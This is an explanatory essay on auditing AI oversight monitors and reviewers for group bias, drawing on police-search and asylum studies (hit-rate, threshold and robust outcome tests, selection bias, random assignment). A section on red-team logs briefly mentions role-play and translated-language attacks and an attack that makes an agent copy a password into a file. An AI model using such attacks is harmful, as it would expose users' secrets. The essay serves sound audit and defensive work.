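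They applied this to searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. About 63% of the searches were of Black drivers, who made up only 18% of motorists on the road. Officers found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers and 32% of the white drivers they searched, a difference that chance could easily produce. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the gap in search rates between Black and white drivers was consistent with unprejudiced policing. The hit rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, which by the same logic suggests prejudice against them.

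The conclusion depends heavily on the model. Critics objected that the model requires drivers to know exactly how likely the police are to search them. Dharmapala, in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, a later article with the same main title, allowed for offenders whom the police never see and for offences of different severity. With those changes, the Maryland data were as consistent with prejudice against Black men as with no prejudice. Persico and Todd (2008), in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, defended the original approach with further evidence from Maryland. The model seems a poor fit for AI oversight in most cases. A spammer who tests a filter every day might adjust to it, but a user who breaks a rule by accident does not respond to the flag rate.

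In 2006, the economists Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang tested for prejudice by comparing groups of officers. If white officers search Black drivers more often than Black officers do, they should also search white drivers more often, provided neither group is prejudiced. If the order flips, at least one group is treating drivers differently by race. Simoiu and colleagues note that the test cannot detect a bias that both groups of officers share. An auditor could compare two AI monitors in the same way but would face the same limit, and two monitors built on the same model might well share a bias.

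Simoiu and colleagues proposed the threshold test, which estimates the thresholds themselves. It assumes that each case has a risk *p*, drawn from a distribution for its group and location, and that officers search when *p* exceeds the threshold *t*. The search rate is the share of the distribution above *t*, and the hit rate is the average *p* among the cases searched. The test then finds the distributions and thresholds that best reproduce the observed search and hit rates.

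Each group in each police department supplies two observed numbers, the search rate and the hit rate, but the model has three unknowns for each pair. These are a threshold and the mean and concentration of a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. To reduce the number of unknowns, the researchers assumed that the mean and concentration each combine one effect for the group with one for the department. With *R* groups and *D* departments, that leaves 2(*D* + *R* − 1) + *DR* unknowns and 2*DR* observed rates. Three groups and five departments are just enough, with 29 unknowns and 30 rates. Two groups are never enough, because there are 4*D* + 2 unknowns and only 4*D* rates. The method also uses prior assumptions about plausible values, which would influence the results more in an audit of one monitor and two languages.

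The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates alone suggest bias against Asian drivers and only slight bias against Black drivers, but the estimated thresholds suggest little or no bias against Asian drivers and substantial bias against Black drivers. As a check, the researchers replaced race with the day of the week, and separately with the season, and found only small differences in the thresholds. They could not rule out that officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched Black and Hispanic drivers, which might justify a lower threshold.

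*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) found that hit rates and thresholds diverged even more clearly in state patrol records. Searches of Black and white drivers had the same hit rate, 28%, but the estimated threshold for a search was 16% for Black drivers and 20% for white drivers. The data also show that a log can record group membership badly. In Texas, officers had listed only 37% of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames as Hispanic, compared with 79% in Arizona, and the researchers had to relabel many of the rest.

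These thresholds may not depend much on the choice of a beta distribution. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) replaced it with a different family of curves and reanalysed 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York. The new thresholds had a correlation of 0.95 with the old ones, and the calculation took less than a minute instead of nearly two hours. However, both versions assume a single smooth curve for each group and location, and the data cannot fully confirm either version.

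### The robust outcome test

*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) introduces the robust outcome test, which combines the two simple comparisons and avoids estimating the curves. The test indicates bias against a group only if overseers flag that group more often and those flags prove right less often. If the two comparisons point in different directions, the result is inconclusive.

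Let $R$ be the true probability that a case is a violation, given what the overseer can see. The overseer flags a case in group $g$ when $R \ge t_g$. The flag rate and hit rate are then

$$F_g = \Pr(R \ge t_g \mid g), \qquad H_g = E[R \mid R \ge t_g,\, g]$$

With the groups labelled to match the running example, the theorem is that, under one assumption about the two groups' risks,

$$F_B > F_A \ \text{ and } \ H_B < H_A \quad \Longrightarrow \quad t_B < t_A$$

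If group B receives more flags and those flags prove right less often, the overseer must be using a lower threshold for group B.

The assumption is the monotone likelihood ratio property. If $f_A(r)$ and $f_B(r)$ describe how common each level of risk is in the two groups, the ratio $f_B(r)/f_A(r)$ must only rise or only fall as $r$ increases. Equivalently, group B's share of the cases at each level of risk must move in only one direction as risk increases. If group B makes up 40% of the cases with a 1% risk and 60% of those with a 20% risk, its share cannot drop to 50% at a risk of 80%.

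The proof is in the Gaebler and Goel supplement. Under the assumption, if both groups faced the same threshold, the group with the higher base rate would have flag and hit rates at least as high as the other group's. Now suppose that the overseer is not harsher on group B, so $t_B \ge t_A$.

- If group B has the lower base rate, the overseer would flag it no more often than group A at a common threshold. Raising group B's threshold can only reduce its flags, so the benchmark test cannot point against group B.
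- If group B has the higher base rate, its hit rate would be no lower than group A's at a common threshold. Raising the threshold can only increase that hit rate, so the outcome test cannot point against group B.

In both cases, at least one comparison is right. The auditor does not know which, but when they agree it doesn't matter.

The theorem fails without the assumption. Simoiu and colleagues had already constructed two situations with identical rates, in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Both comparisons suggest bias against red drivers. This is correct in the first situation, where the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue. In the second, the thresholds are 30% for red and 25% for blue, so the police are harsher on blue drivers. But police in the second situation can also tell guilty from innocent more easily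 among blue drivers, which lowers their search rate and raises their hit rate. Roughly, the assumption requires that the overseer can judge both groups about equally well.

Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption on estimated risks from lending, bail decisions, police searches and law school admissions. It held approximately in all four. They then used those estimates to simulate decisions with every combination of thresholds for Black and white people. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, or discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-maker favoured. When the robust test was conclusive, it nearly always had the direction right. It was inconclusive more often where base rates differed greatly, as in the law school data.

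They also applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California law enforcement agencies made in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people when deciding whom to search, and that 32 discriminated against Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test instead indicated that about a third of the agencies searched white people on less evidence than Black people.

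Gaebler and Goel regard that last result as implausible because it conflicts with earlier research on policing. Their argument is reasonable, but much of that research used similar methods, so it is not an independent check. Gaebler and Goel also could not test the key assumption on the California data, because officers recorded many details only when they searched someone. The evidence that the assumption holds there comes from similar data elsewhere. The test gives a direction but not a size, so the 33 agencies may include both slight and severe cases.

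Bias, as defined here, can be unintentional. An AI monitor might use the same threshold for every language, flagging any action it scores above 0.70. If it overestimates the risk of group B's actions, a score of 0.70 represents a lower true risk in group B, so the monitor is still applying a double standard.

### Results for the running example

In the running example, group B has more flags than group A (416 against 258), so the benchmark test suggests bias against group B. Group B also has a higher hit rate (77% against 62%), so the outcome test suggests bias against group A. Because the two tests disagree, the robust test is inconclusive.

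Now suppose the monitor wrongly flags 3% of innocent actions in group B and still catches 80% of its violations. Group B then receives 608 flags, 320 correct and 288 false, so its hit rate falls to 53%. Both comparisons now suggest that the monitor treats group B worse. The gap in hit rates is about 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 17, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

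That calculation assumes that someone correctly checked all 866 flags. With only 50 checked flags, 25 from each group, the margin of error would be about 27 points. People at Anthropic review roughly 50 transcripts each week, so an auditor who gets human verdicts at a similar rate might have to pool several months of them.

### Equal error rates or equal thresholds

The robust outcome test checks for unequal thresholds, and the original monitor flags group A's actions at a lower risk. The test's result for this monitor can therefore be inconclusive even though its error rates are the same in both groups.

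The curves that Pierson and colleagues used in their fast threshold test make it possible to put numbers on this. They treat the overseer's evidence as a score with a bell-shaped distribution among innocent cases and another, of equal width but further to the right, among violations. If the monitor catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions, a violation is about 10.5 times as likely as an innocent action to score exactly at the cutoff. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of a violation before seeing the evidence gives the odds for an action at the cutoff:

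$$\text{Group A: } \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 10.5 \approx 0.21 \qquad \text{Group B: } \frac{0.04}{0.96} \times 10.5 \approx 0.44$$

These odds correspond to risks of about 18% and 30%. The monitor therefore flags a group A action with a 20% risk and passes a group B action with a 25% risk.

A company could lower group B's threshold to 18% to match. The monitor would then catch 86% of group B's violations instead of 80%, but its false positive rate there would rise from 1% to 1.8%. Innocent users in group B would be nearly twice as likely as those in group A to be flagged. The table compares these options and a fourth possibility for group B, in which the monitor has weaker evidence.

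| | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags | Hit rate | Risk at threshold | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 1% | 258 | 62% | 18% | |
| Group B, same error rates | 80% | 1% | 416 | 77% | 30% | Inconclusive |
| Group B, same threshold | 86% | 1.8% | 514 | 67% | 18% | Inconclusive |
| Group B, more false positives | 80% | 3% | 608 | 53% | 15% | Bias against B |
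| Group B, weaker evidence | 78% | 2.4% | 542 | 58% | 18% | Bias against B |

When the evidence is equally good but imperfect in both groups and their base rates differ, no choice of thresholds can equalise both the risk at the threshold and the error rates. The case for equal thresholds is that a wasted review is equally bad in either language, and so is a missed violation. Lowering group B's threshold from 30% to 18% would catch 23 more violations but add 75 false flags. If that trade is worth making in group A, it is hard to see why it would not be in group B.

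The argument for equal error rates is that innocent users in group B don't deserve extra suspicion because of other people's violations. This argument is stronger when a flag leads to a suspended account than when it leads to a reviewer reading a transcript. It probably matters little if the "users" are copies of one company's agents. An auditor should decide which standard applies before running the test, because a monitor can pass one and fail the other.

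The ordinary outcome test also gives the wrong answer when the thresholds are equal. Group A's hit rate is 62% and group B's is 67%, which looks like bias against group A. The rates differ because of infra-marginality again, since more of group B's flagged actions are far above the threshold.

The robust test avoids that mistake, but it misses a good deal of bias. If group A's threshold stays at 18% and the evidence is equally good in both groups, the test will not indicate bias against group B until group B's threshold falls below about 14%. Detecting bias against group A is much harder, because group B's threshold would have to exceed about 74% before the monitor flagged group B less often than group A. An inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence of fairness, especially for the group with the lower base rate.

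The "weaker evidence" row shows a more serious problem, because the test indicates bias against group B even though the thresholds are the same. The monitor is worse at distinguishing violations from innocent actions in group B's language, which breaks the monotone likelihood ratio property. Gaebler and Goel warn that the test can fail when one group is substantially easier to judge. This could easily happen with a monitor trained mostly on English data.

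The auditor would be wrong to conclude that the monitor had a lower threshold for group B, but would still have reason for concern. Innocent users in group B face 2.4 times the risk of a false flag, and a monitor that interpreted their language more accurately could reduce that risk. Gaebler and Goel make a similar point about redlining, in which lenders ignored good evidence of individual creditworthiness and used its absence to justify refusing loans. They acknowledge that risk-adjusted regression may be a better choice if the auditor can reliably estimate each action's risk.

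### When the reviewer has seen the flag

Both forms of the outcome test assume the log records hits correctly. This is often reasonable for police searches, since an officer either finds a gun or does not. Gaebler and Goel thought California's records of contraband were generally accurate, though they list the need for unbiased outcomes as a limitation of the test. In AI oversight, a hit is often a reviewer's opinion, and the reviewer has usually seen the flag and perhaps the monitor's explanation for it.

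If reviewers wrongly uphold the same share of false flags in both groups, the gap in hit rates shrinks but keeps its direction. In the example with the 3% false positive rate, upholding a fifth of the false flags in each group would reduce the gap from 9.4 points to 7.5. But the gap can disappear if reviewers make this mistake more often in one group. If they upheld a fifth of the false flags in group B and none in group A, group B's recorded hit rate would be 378 out of 608, or 62%, which would eliminate the gap, and the robust test would no longer point against group B.

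Reviewers could plausibly make such an error. One who reads group B's language poorly may defer to the monitor's explanation, and one who, like the monitor, treats awkward phrasing as suspicious may find it convincing. Either reviewer is most likely to uphold false flags in group B, where the monitor raises too many of them.

The opposite error can make a fair monitor look biased. The original monitor has the same error rates in both groups, but if reviewers wrongly overturn a quarter of its correct flags in group B, the recorded hit rate there drops from 77% to 58%. That is below group A's 62%, so both comparisons suggest bias against group B. To tell whether the monitor or its reviewers caused the gap, an auditor needs verdicts from people who did not know which actions the monitor had flagged.

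## Cases and outcomes missing from the log

Even if reviewers judged every flag correctly, an auditor would still have an incomplete record. A case can be missing from an oversight log, or only half recorded, for three reasons:

- Nobody examined it. A company may monitor only a sample of transcripts, or an AI agent may run on a server that the monitor does not cover.
- The overseer decided it, but outcomes exist for only one kind of decision. This is the problem of selective labels.
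- The overseer decided it, but nobody recorded the decision. A reviewer may open a flagged transcript, find it harmless and close it without filling in the form.

Neither unexamined cases nor undocumented decisions leave an entry in the log, so an auditor can't tell them apart from the log alone. Wider monitoring would reduce the number of unexamined cases, but it wouldn't make reviewers document their decisions.

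### Outcomes known for only one decision

In the running example, we cannot tell from the log how many violations the monitor missed. The monitor's sensitivity for group A could in principle be anything from 1.6%, if all 9,742 unflagged actions broke a rule, to 100%, if none did.

Auditors can't reliably fill in missing outcomes by assuming that unflagged cases break the rule as often as flagged cases that look similar in the log. Suppose 100 actions match on every recorded detail, and the monitor flagged 20 of them, 15 correctly. This doesn't mean that 75% of the other 80 were violations too, because the monitor presumably picked those 20 based on something in the transcripts that the log omits.

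Selective labels also distort comparisons between monitors. Suppose a company tests a new monitor on old transcripts, and the new monitor flags 300 of them. The old monitor had flagged 200 of these, and reviewers had confirmed 150 of those 200 flags. Nobody checked the other 100 transcripts, so the new monitor's hit rate could be anywhere from 50% to 83%. If the company counts unchecked cases as false flags, it will tend to favour whichever new monitor most resembles the old one.

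Sometimes the log lacks outcomes for the flagged cases. When a monitor blocks an agent's action, nobody sees what the action would have done, so the company observes harm only from actions that the monitor allowed. Reviewers can label a random sample of unflagged cases where they can judge the transcript. Randomly assigning cases to stricter and more lenient overseers can reveal some of the missing outcomes for flagged cases, because lenient overseers let through cases that strict ones would have stopped.

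### Decisions nobody recorded

Undocumented decisions can matter a great deal, as police stops in New York show. In 2013 a federal court ruled that the city police department's stop-and-frisk practices violated the Constitution, and it appointed the lawyer Peter Zimroth to supervise reforms. Officers reported 685,724 stops in 2011 but only 13,459 in 2019. Part of the drop probably came from officers leaving more stops unreported. Zimroth (2021) wrote in *Thirteenth Report of the Independent Monitor* that audits from 2018 and 2019 used police radio traffic to identify stops and found that officers had failed to document about 36% of them.

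Other checks for unreported stops produced different results. Officers had filed no report in 7% of the cases where a civilian complained about a stop. In an experiment, officers with body cameras filed 39% more stop reports than officers without them.

The recorded stops showed no significant racial differences in frisks after the reforms, and none in the use of force from 2014. After Zimroth's team adjusted for missing stops, Black people appeared 8 to 14 percentage points more likely to be frisked between 2016 and 2019, and about 7 points more likely to experience force between 2017 and 2019. These differences disappeared at the low end of the estimates of how many stops were missing. Zimroth concluded that the department could not demonstrate compliance without complete data, which leaves open whether officers were still discriminating.

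Since July 2024, New York City law has required the police department to report all investigative encounters, including those for which officers need no reasonable suspicion, according to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*. This broader requirement cannot by itself ensure that officers report every encounter.

AI monitors usually write their own log entries, so they are less likely than human reviewers to leave decisions out. Entries can still be missing if a monitor crashes or someone switches off its logging. To check human reviewers, an auditor could use the idea behind the radio audits and compare the oversight log with a record that reviewers do not control, such as the system's list of which transcripts they opened. If reviewers opened 500 transcripts and recorded 400 verdicts, up to 100 decisions might be missing, and the auditor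 could look at the transcripts without verdicts.

### How bias in the first decision hides bias in the second

In many oversight processes, a monitor escalates some cases and a human reviewer then upholds or dismisses them. If the log includes only the escalated cases, a biased monitor can make the whole process look lenient towards the group that the monitor treats worse.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 serious cases and 100 minor ones. The monitor escalates every serious case, but minor cases only from group B. The reviewer upholds every serious case and half of the minor ones.

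| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases escalated | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Minor cases escalated | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Serious cases upheld | 100 | 100 |
| Minor cases upheld | 0 | 50 |
| Upheld, as a share of escalated cases | 100% | 75% |
| Upheld, as a share of all cases | 50% | 75% |

Both groups' serious cases had the same outcomes, but only group B's users faced any penalty for minor ones. An auditor who saw only the escalated cases would find that the reviewer upheld 100% of group A's and 75% of group B's, and might wrongly conclude that group B was treated more leniently.

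*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) analyses this problem in police records. Officers decide whom to stop and then whether to use force, but the records contain only people they stopped. If officers stop white civilians only for serious behaviour and stop minority civilians for almost anything, the recorded white civilians will on average have done something worse. Comparing how often officers used force against each group will then understate bias against minorities or hide it. Adding control variables may not help, because the groups often differ in how suspicious the officer was, which the records do not capture.

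The size of the error depends on $\rho$, the share of group B's logged cases that would not be in the log if they had come from group A. Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the shares of escalated cases that the reviewer upholds. If group B's cases had come from group A, the monitor would have escalated only a fraction $1-\rho$ of them, and the reviewer would have upheld those at the rate $U_A$. The excess in group B is therefore

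$$U_B - (1-\rho)\,U_A = (U_B - U_A) + \rho\,U_A$$

In the example, half of group B's escalated cases are minor ones that the monitor would have ignored in group A, so $\rho$ is 0.5. The raw gap is −25 points and the correction adds 50, so the excess is 25% of group B's 200 escalated cases, or 50 cases. These are the minor cases that the reviewer upheld.

The formula requires four assumptions. No case can receive a penalty without being escalated, and the log must contain every escalated case. The monitor must never escalate a case only because it came from group A. The groups' cases must also be comparable before the monitor sees them, at least after the auditor controls for recorded details.

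Knox and colleagues also estimated an effect for everyone police stopped, of whatever race, but they could calculate only bounds, meaning the smallest and largest effects that fit the data. If the log in the example does not record which cases were serious, an auditor faces the same problem. Group B's 75% could consist of 100% of serious cases and 50% of minor ones, or of 75% of each. The auditor needs to know which to work out how group A's cases would have fared in group B. Across all 300 escalated cases, treating everyone as group B instead of group A would add 50 upheld decisions in the first situation and 25 in the second. The bounds are therefore about 8% and 17%, if we also assume that reviewers uphold serious cases at least as often as minor ones.

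An auditor can't get $\rho$ from the log either, and needs another source for it. The log would look the same if group B had 200 serious cases and the reviewer upheld only 150 of them, but then $\rho$ would be zero and the reviewer really would have been lenient.

### The New York estimates

Knox and colleagues applied the method to roughly five million pedestrian stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had used to study police use of force. They based $\rho$ on research that compared stops with previous arrests in the same kinds of neighbourhood. That research implied that about 32% of stops of Black civilians would not have happened if the civilians had been white.

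They checked this against hit rates, the share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime. The rate was 2.5% for Black civilians and 3.8% for similar white civilians. If the extra stops of Black civilians never produced evidence, they would have to make up 34% of all stops of Black civilians to explain the gap. If some did produce evidence, the share would have to be higher. The 34% figure agrees well with the earlier estimate, though both come from data on the same police department.

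Officers used force against Black and Hispanic civilians about 780,000 times in these records. An analysis that ignored bias in stops would attribute 10% of those incidents to discrimination, compared with 39% after correcting for that bias.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, disclosed a coding error in one of the original tables. The bounds for Black civilians had used a $\rho$ of 35%, the value for Hispanic civilians, instead of 32%. Correcting the error slightly lowers the minimum excess in handcuffing of Black civilians, from 16.6 to about 15.5 per 1,000 stops, because the adjustment to the lower bound is proportional to $\rho$. An unadjusted comparison gives an excess of about 4.

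The assumption that encounters are comparable matters much more. In *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026) reanalysed the same records and also found a substantial racial disparity in force after allowing for biased stops. But they questioned whether discrimination explains it. Officers who use force readily may also patrol blocks with more minority residents, which could produce the disparity even if no officer treated two people differently because of race. Small departures from comparability were enough to overturn the conclusion that officers discriminated. Census data suggested that most patrol areas were mixed enough to allow such departures, although this does not show that they occurred.

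AI monitors that read every transcript don't select which cases to observe, but the way cases are assigned to their human reviewers may create a similar problem. If the strictest reviewers work the shift when most of group B's cases arrive, group B will get worse outcomes even if every reviewer treats both groups alike.

### Whether an auditor can study the second decision alone

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, objected that researchers can sometimes measure bias in a later decision even when bias affected which cases entered the records. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an arrest report and decides whether to press charges. Any discrimination by the police in making the arrest happened before the prosecutor saw the report, so a researcher can still ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently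 if the same report had described a person of another race.

To answer this from records, the researcher needs a condition called subset ignorability. For a reviewer who handles escalated cases, it is

$$Y(g) \perp G \mid X,\ M=1$$

Here $G$ is the group the reviewer perceives, $Y(g)$ is the decision the reviewer would make on perceiving group $g$, $X$ is everything on record about the case, and $M=1$ means the case reached the reviewer. The symbol $\perp$ means "is statistically unrelated to". The condition requires that, among escalated cases with the same recorded details, the reviewer would treat the two groups' cases alike if they all appeared to come from the same group. Each kind of case must also occur in both groups, a requirement called overlap. The researcher then compares the groups within each set of matching cases and averages the differences.

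Suppose the log in the worked example records whether each case was serious. The reviewer upheld all the serious cases in both groups, so those decisions show no sign of bias. The minor cases have no counterparts in group A, so overlap fails and the auditor must leave them out. The reviewer may have been fair. The 50 extra penalties arose because the monitor sent the reviewer minor cases from only one group.

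*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) replied that subset ignorability is much less plausible than it sounds. Suppose officers stop white civilians for assault but stop minority civilians for both assault and jaywalking. The white and minority civilians in the records then differ in ways the records may not show, and officers are unlikely to use force equally often against jaywalkers and people committing assault. Knox and colleagues proved that, in general, subset ignorability holds only if different sources of bias cancel exactly. The exceptions they listed are cases where the first decision was unbiased or where no unrecorded factor influences both decisions.

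Those exceptions narrow the disagreement considerably. When one officer decides both to stop someone and to use force, the officer's unrecorded mood and suspicion affect both decisions. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are difficult and single out police use of force. A prosecutor who makes the second decision from a written file alone is a different case, because a researcher with the same file has everything that influenced that decision except the prosecutor's own habits.

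AI oversight often resembles the prosecutor's situation. If a company keeps the transcript and any explanation the monitor gave, an auditor can see what the reviewer saw and can reasonably test the reviewer for bias by comparing similar escalated cases. This test would be much less reasonable if the reviewer also chose which transcripts to open.

Even with a complete file, the auditor would be testing only the reviewer. If the monitor described group B's actions in more alarming language, a reviewer who responded consistently to that language would pass the audit, but group B would still suffer. An auditor who wants to know how users fare has to examine the monitor and the reviewer together.

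### Counting the cases that never entered the log

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021), in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, offered a simpler measure of the combined effect in the same journal as the original article. They warned that an average effect among people whom police stopped can mislead. Even if officers discriminate against a group in both stops and force, that average can point the other way. They proposed a ratio of risks for everyone whom police encounter, stopped or not. With $n$ for the number of cases in the log and $N$ for the number of all cases, it is

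$$\frac{U_B}{U_A} \times \frac{n_B/n_A}{N_B/N_A}$$

The second fraction corrects for how overrepresented group B is in the log. In the worked example, the raw ratio is 0.75. Group B has twice as many logged cases as group A but the same number of cases overall, so the correction doubles the ratio to 1.5. This matches the last row of the table, where the reviewer upheld 75% of all group B cases and 50% of all group A cases. The calculation does not require $\rho$.

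In New York, the raw risk of force was 29% higher for Black civilians than for white civilians. The corrected risk was 13.6 to 32.3 times as high, depending on which survey the researchers used to estimate $N_B/N_A$. These estimates deserve considerable caution because the correction multiplies the raw ratio by at least 10, which makes the result depend mostly on the surveys. The surveys count residents or people who had contact with the police, not the people whom officers saw, and Zhao and colleagues call them crude approximations.

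They also thought missing stops were not a major concern, because New York officers must report every stop. The later radio audits show that this requirement does not reliably ensure reporting. But under-reporting may have been rarer before 2013, when senior officers were still pressing local commanders for more stop reports.

A company that runs a monitor can usually count how many actions from each group the monitor read, which gives $N_A$ and $N_B$ directly. These totals are easy to keep, and without them an auditor of escalated cases would have to guess, as the New York researchers did. Even with the totals, the ratio will exceed 1 for a fair monitor if group B really has more serious cases, for the same reason that the benchmark test is misleading when base rates differ.

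### What red-team logs cover

A red-team log contains only the attacks that someone thought of and tried. Suppose a team makes 300 role-play attacks, of which 15 succeed, and 100 attacks translated into a less common language, of which 30 succeed. The overall success rate is 11%. If real attackers used the two methods equally often, their success rate would be 17.5%. An auditor can reweight the log this way for any kind of attack that the team tried often enough, but reweighting can't estimate the success rate of attacks that nobody tried.

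Selection can also reverse a comparison, as it did with the escalated cases. Suppose the team has 100 ideas for attacks in English and 100 in Swahili. It logs only the 20 English ideas that did well in an informal trial, and 16 succeed. It logs all 100 Swahili ideas, and 50 succeed. The logged success rates are 80% and 50%, so the system looks weaker in English. But if the 80 discarded English ideas would all have failed, only 16% of the English ideas would succeed.

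Leaving failures out of the log can also inflate a single success rate. Ten successes in 20 logged attempts is a rate of 50%, but if the team made 200 attempts and left out 180 failures, the actual rate is 5%. Some successful attacks may be logged as failures. If an attack makes an agent copy a password into a file that nobody opens, the red-teamer will probably record that the attack failed.

A falling attack success rate is weak evidence that a system has become safer. If the testers reuse last year's attacks after the developer has blocked them, the rate will fall even if new attacks work as well as ever. An auditor would need to know how the testers chose their attacks, when they gave up on them and whether they logged every attempt.

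### The EU's public record of moderation decisions

Most oversight logs are private, but the European Union requires online platforms to publish part of theirs. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must normally give the user a statement of reasons. It must also send the statement, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The smallest companies are exempt, and platforms don't have to give a statement for bulk commercial spam.

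Each statement describes the restriction, the law or rule behind it, the kind of violation, and whether the platform used automation to find the content or make the decision. It does not include the post itself, so an auditor cannot judge whether the decision was right. The database also leaves out all content that platforms left up, including posts that users reported and moderators decided to keep. An auditor therefore cannot calculate flag rates, hit rates or sensitivity from it.

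*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million decisions from two months of the database. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, formerly Twitter. The database alone cannot show whether TikTok moderated more strictly, TikTok's users broke more rules, or X reported less of what it did. Most platforms relied heavily on automation, but X reported using none.

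Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, compared 353 million statements from eight large social media platforms with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. Both audits covered the database's first few months, so platforms may report more carefully now. Comparing the database with a second source is still worthwhile, because it can expose missing entries, as well as false ones that look normal.

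### Appeals as evidence of error

The DSA entitles users to appeal to the platform for free, and platforms publish the number of reversals in their transparency reports. A reversal seems to be good evidence that the original decision was wrong, but users choose whether to appeal, and those who do may differ greatly from those who don't.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and that 100 of the removals in group A and 200 in group B are mistakes. Group B's users know less about the appeals process or find the forms hard to read.

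| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 50 | 20 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 50 | 30 |
| Reversals, if every appeal is decided correctly | 50 | 20 |
| Reversals, as a share of appeals | 50% | 40% |
| Reversals, as a share of removals | 5% | 2% |

The platform makes twice as many mistakes with group B as with group A, but both rates suggest that it makes more with group A. A low reversal rate can mean that decisions were accurate, that wronged users gave up, or that the people who heard the appeals deferred to the original decision.

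Appeals still give a minimum number of wrongful removals. If the reversals in the table are correct, the platform wrongly removed at least 20 of group B's posts. Appeals can also reveal a kind of mistake that nobody had thought to look for. The DSA also lets people who reported a post appeal when the platform leaves it up, which produces some outcomes for unflagged cases. But somebody had to notice these cases and care enough to pursue them, so they cannot show how many violations the platform missed.

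## Using random assignment of cases to overseers

A reviewer who upholds far more flags than colleagues may be strict or may have received worse cases. An auditor can't always tell which from the log, because it omits some of what the reviewer saw. But if the company assigns cases at random, the reviewers' cases differ only by chance, even in respects that nobody recorded. Any difference in their decisions that is too large to be chance must then come from the reviewers.

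Few organisations assign cases at random, but many use a rota or a queue, which works nearly as well if nobody can steer particular cases to particular overseers. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment. It lets an auditor measure how much a decision depends on who makes it. If some overseers are much more lenient than others, it can also help fill in outcomes missing from the log.

### How much depends on the overseer

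*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) studied asylum decisions in the United States. Asylum protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution in their own countries. A clerk assigns each application at random to an asylum officer or an immigration judge. The data included about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. The researchers compared judges only with others in the same court, on applicants from the same country. They left out judges who had decided fewer than 50 cases from that country.

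| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Court average | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Albanian | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| Miami, Colombian | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| San Francisco, Indian | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |

Chance can't explain such a spread. A Miami judge with a true grant rate of 30% who decided only 50 cases would almost always grant between 17% and 43% of them. If cases were assigned at random, the Miami judges with grant rates of 5% and 88% would have disagreed on at least 83% of cases had they both decided the same ones.

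Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted a judge as an outlier if the judge's grant rate was more than 50% above or below the court's average. They admit that any such cutoff is arbitrary. This one also cannot identify unusually generous judges in a court with a high average. If a court grants 70% of applications, a generous judge would need a grant rate above 105% to count as an outlier.

An auditor can avoid cutoffs by subtracting the variation that chance would produce from the variation observed. Suppose 20 reviewers each decide 200 randomly assigned flags and uphold 30% on average. Chance alone would give their rates a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, the standard deviation due to differences between reviewers is √(8² − 3.2²), or about 7.3 points.

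This kind of spread, or dispersion, does not show who is right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues rejected quotas for asylum grants partly because there is no reason to assume the average rate is correct. The judge who granted 88% of Colombian claims may have been too trusting, or the others may have been too suspicious. A court where every judge wrongly refused 95% of applicants would have no dispersion. Similar rates can also hide disagreement, since two judges who would each grant half of the same cases might grant opposite halves.

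It is also unclear how much consistency to demand. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* describes the asylum scholar Stephen Legomsky's response to the study. He found the inconsistencies dramatic but cautioned against drastic remedies. If a rule were wrong, making every judge follow it would be a poor remedy.

Random assignment of cases also doesn't reveal which trait of a judge matters. Female immigration judges granted 54% of asylum applications and male judges 37%, and the difference persisted when the researchers controlled for other variables. But judges' gender and past careers were not randomly assigned, and judges who had worked for the immigration enforcement agencies also granted asylum less often. Among asylum officers, men granted slightly more applications than women.

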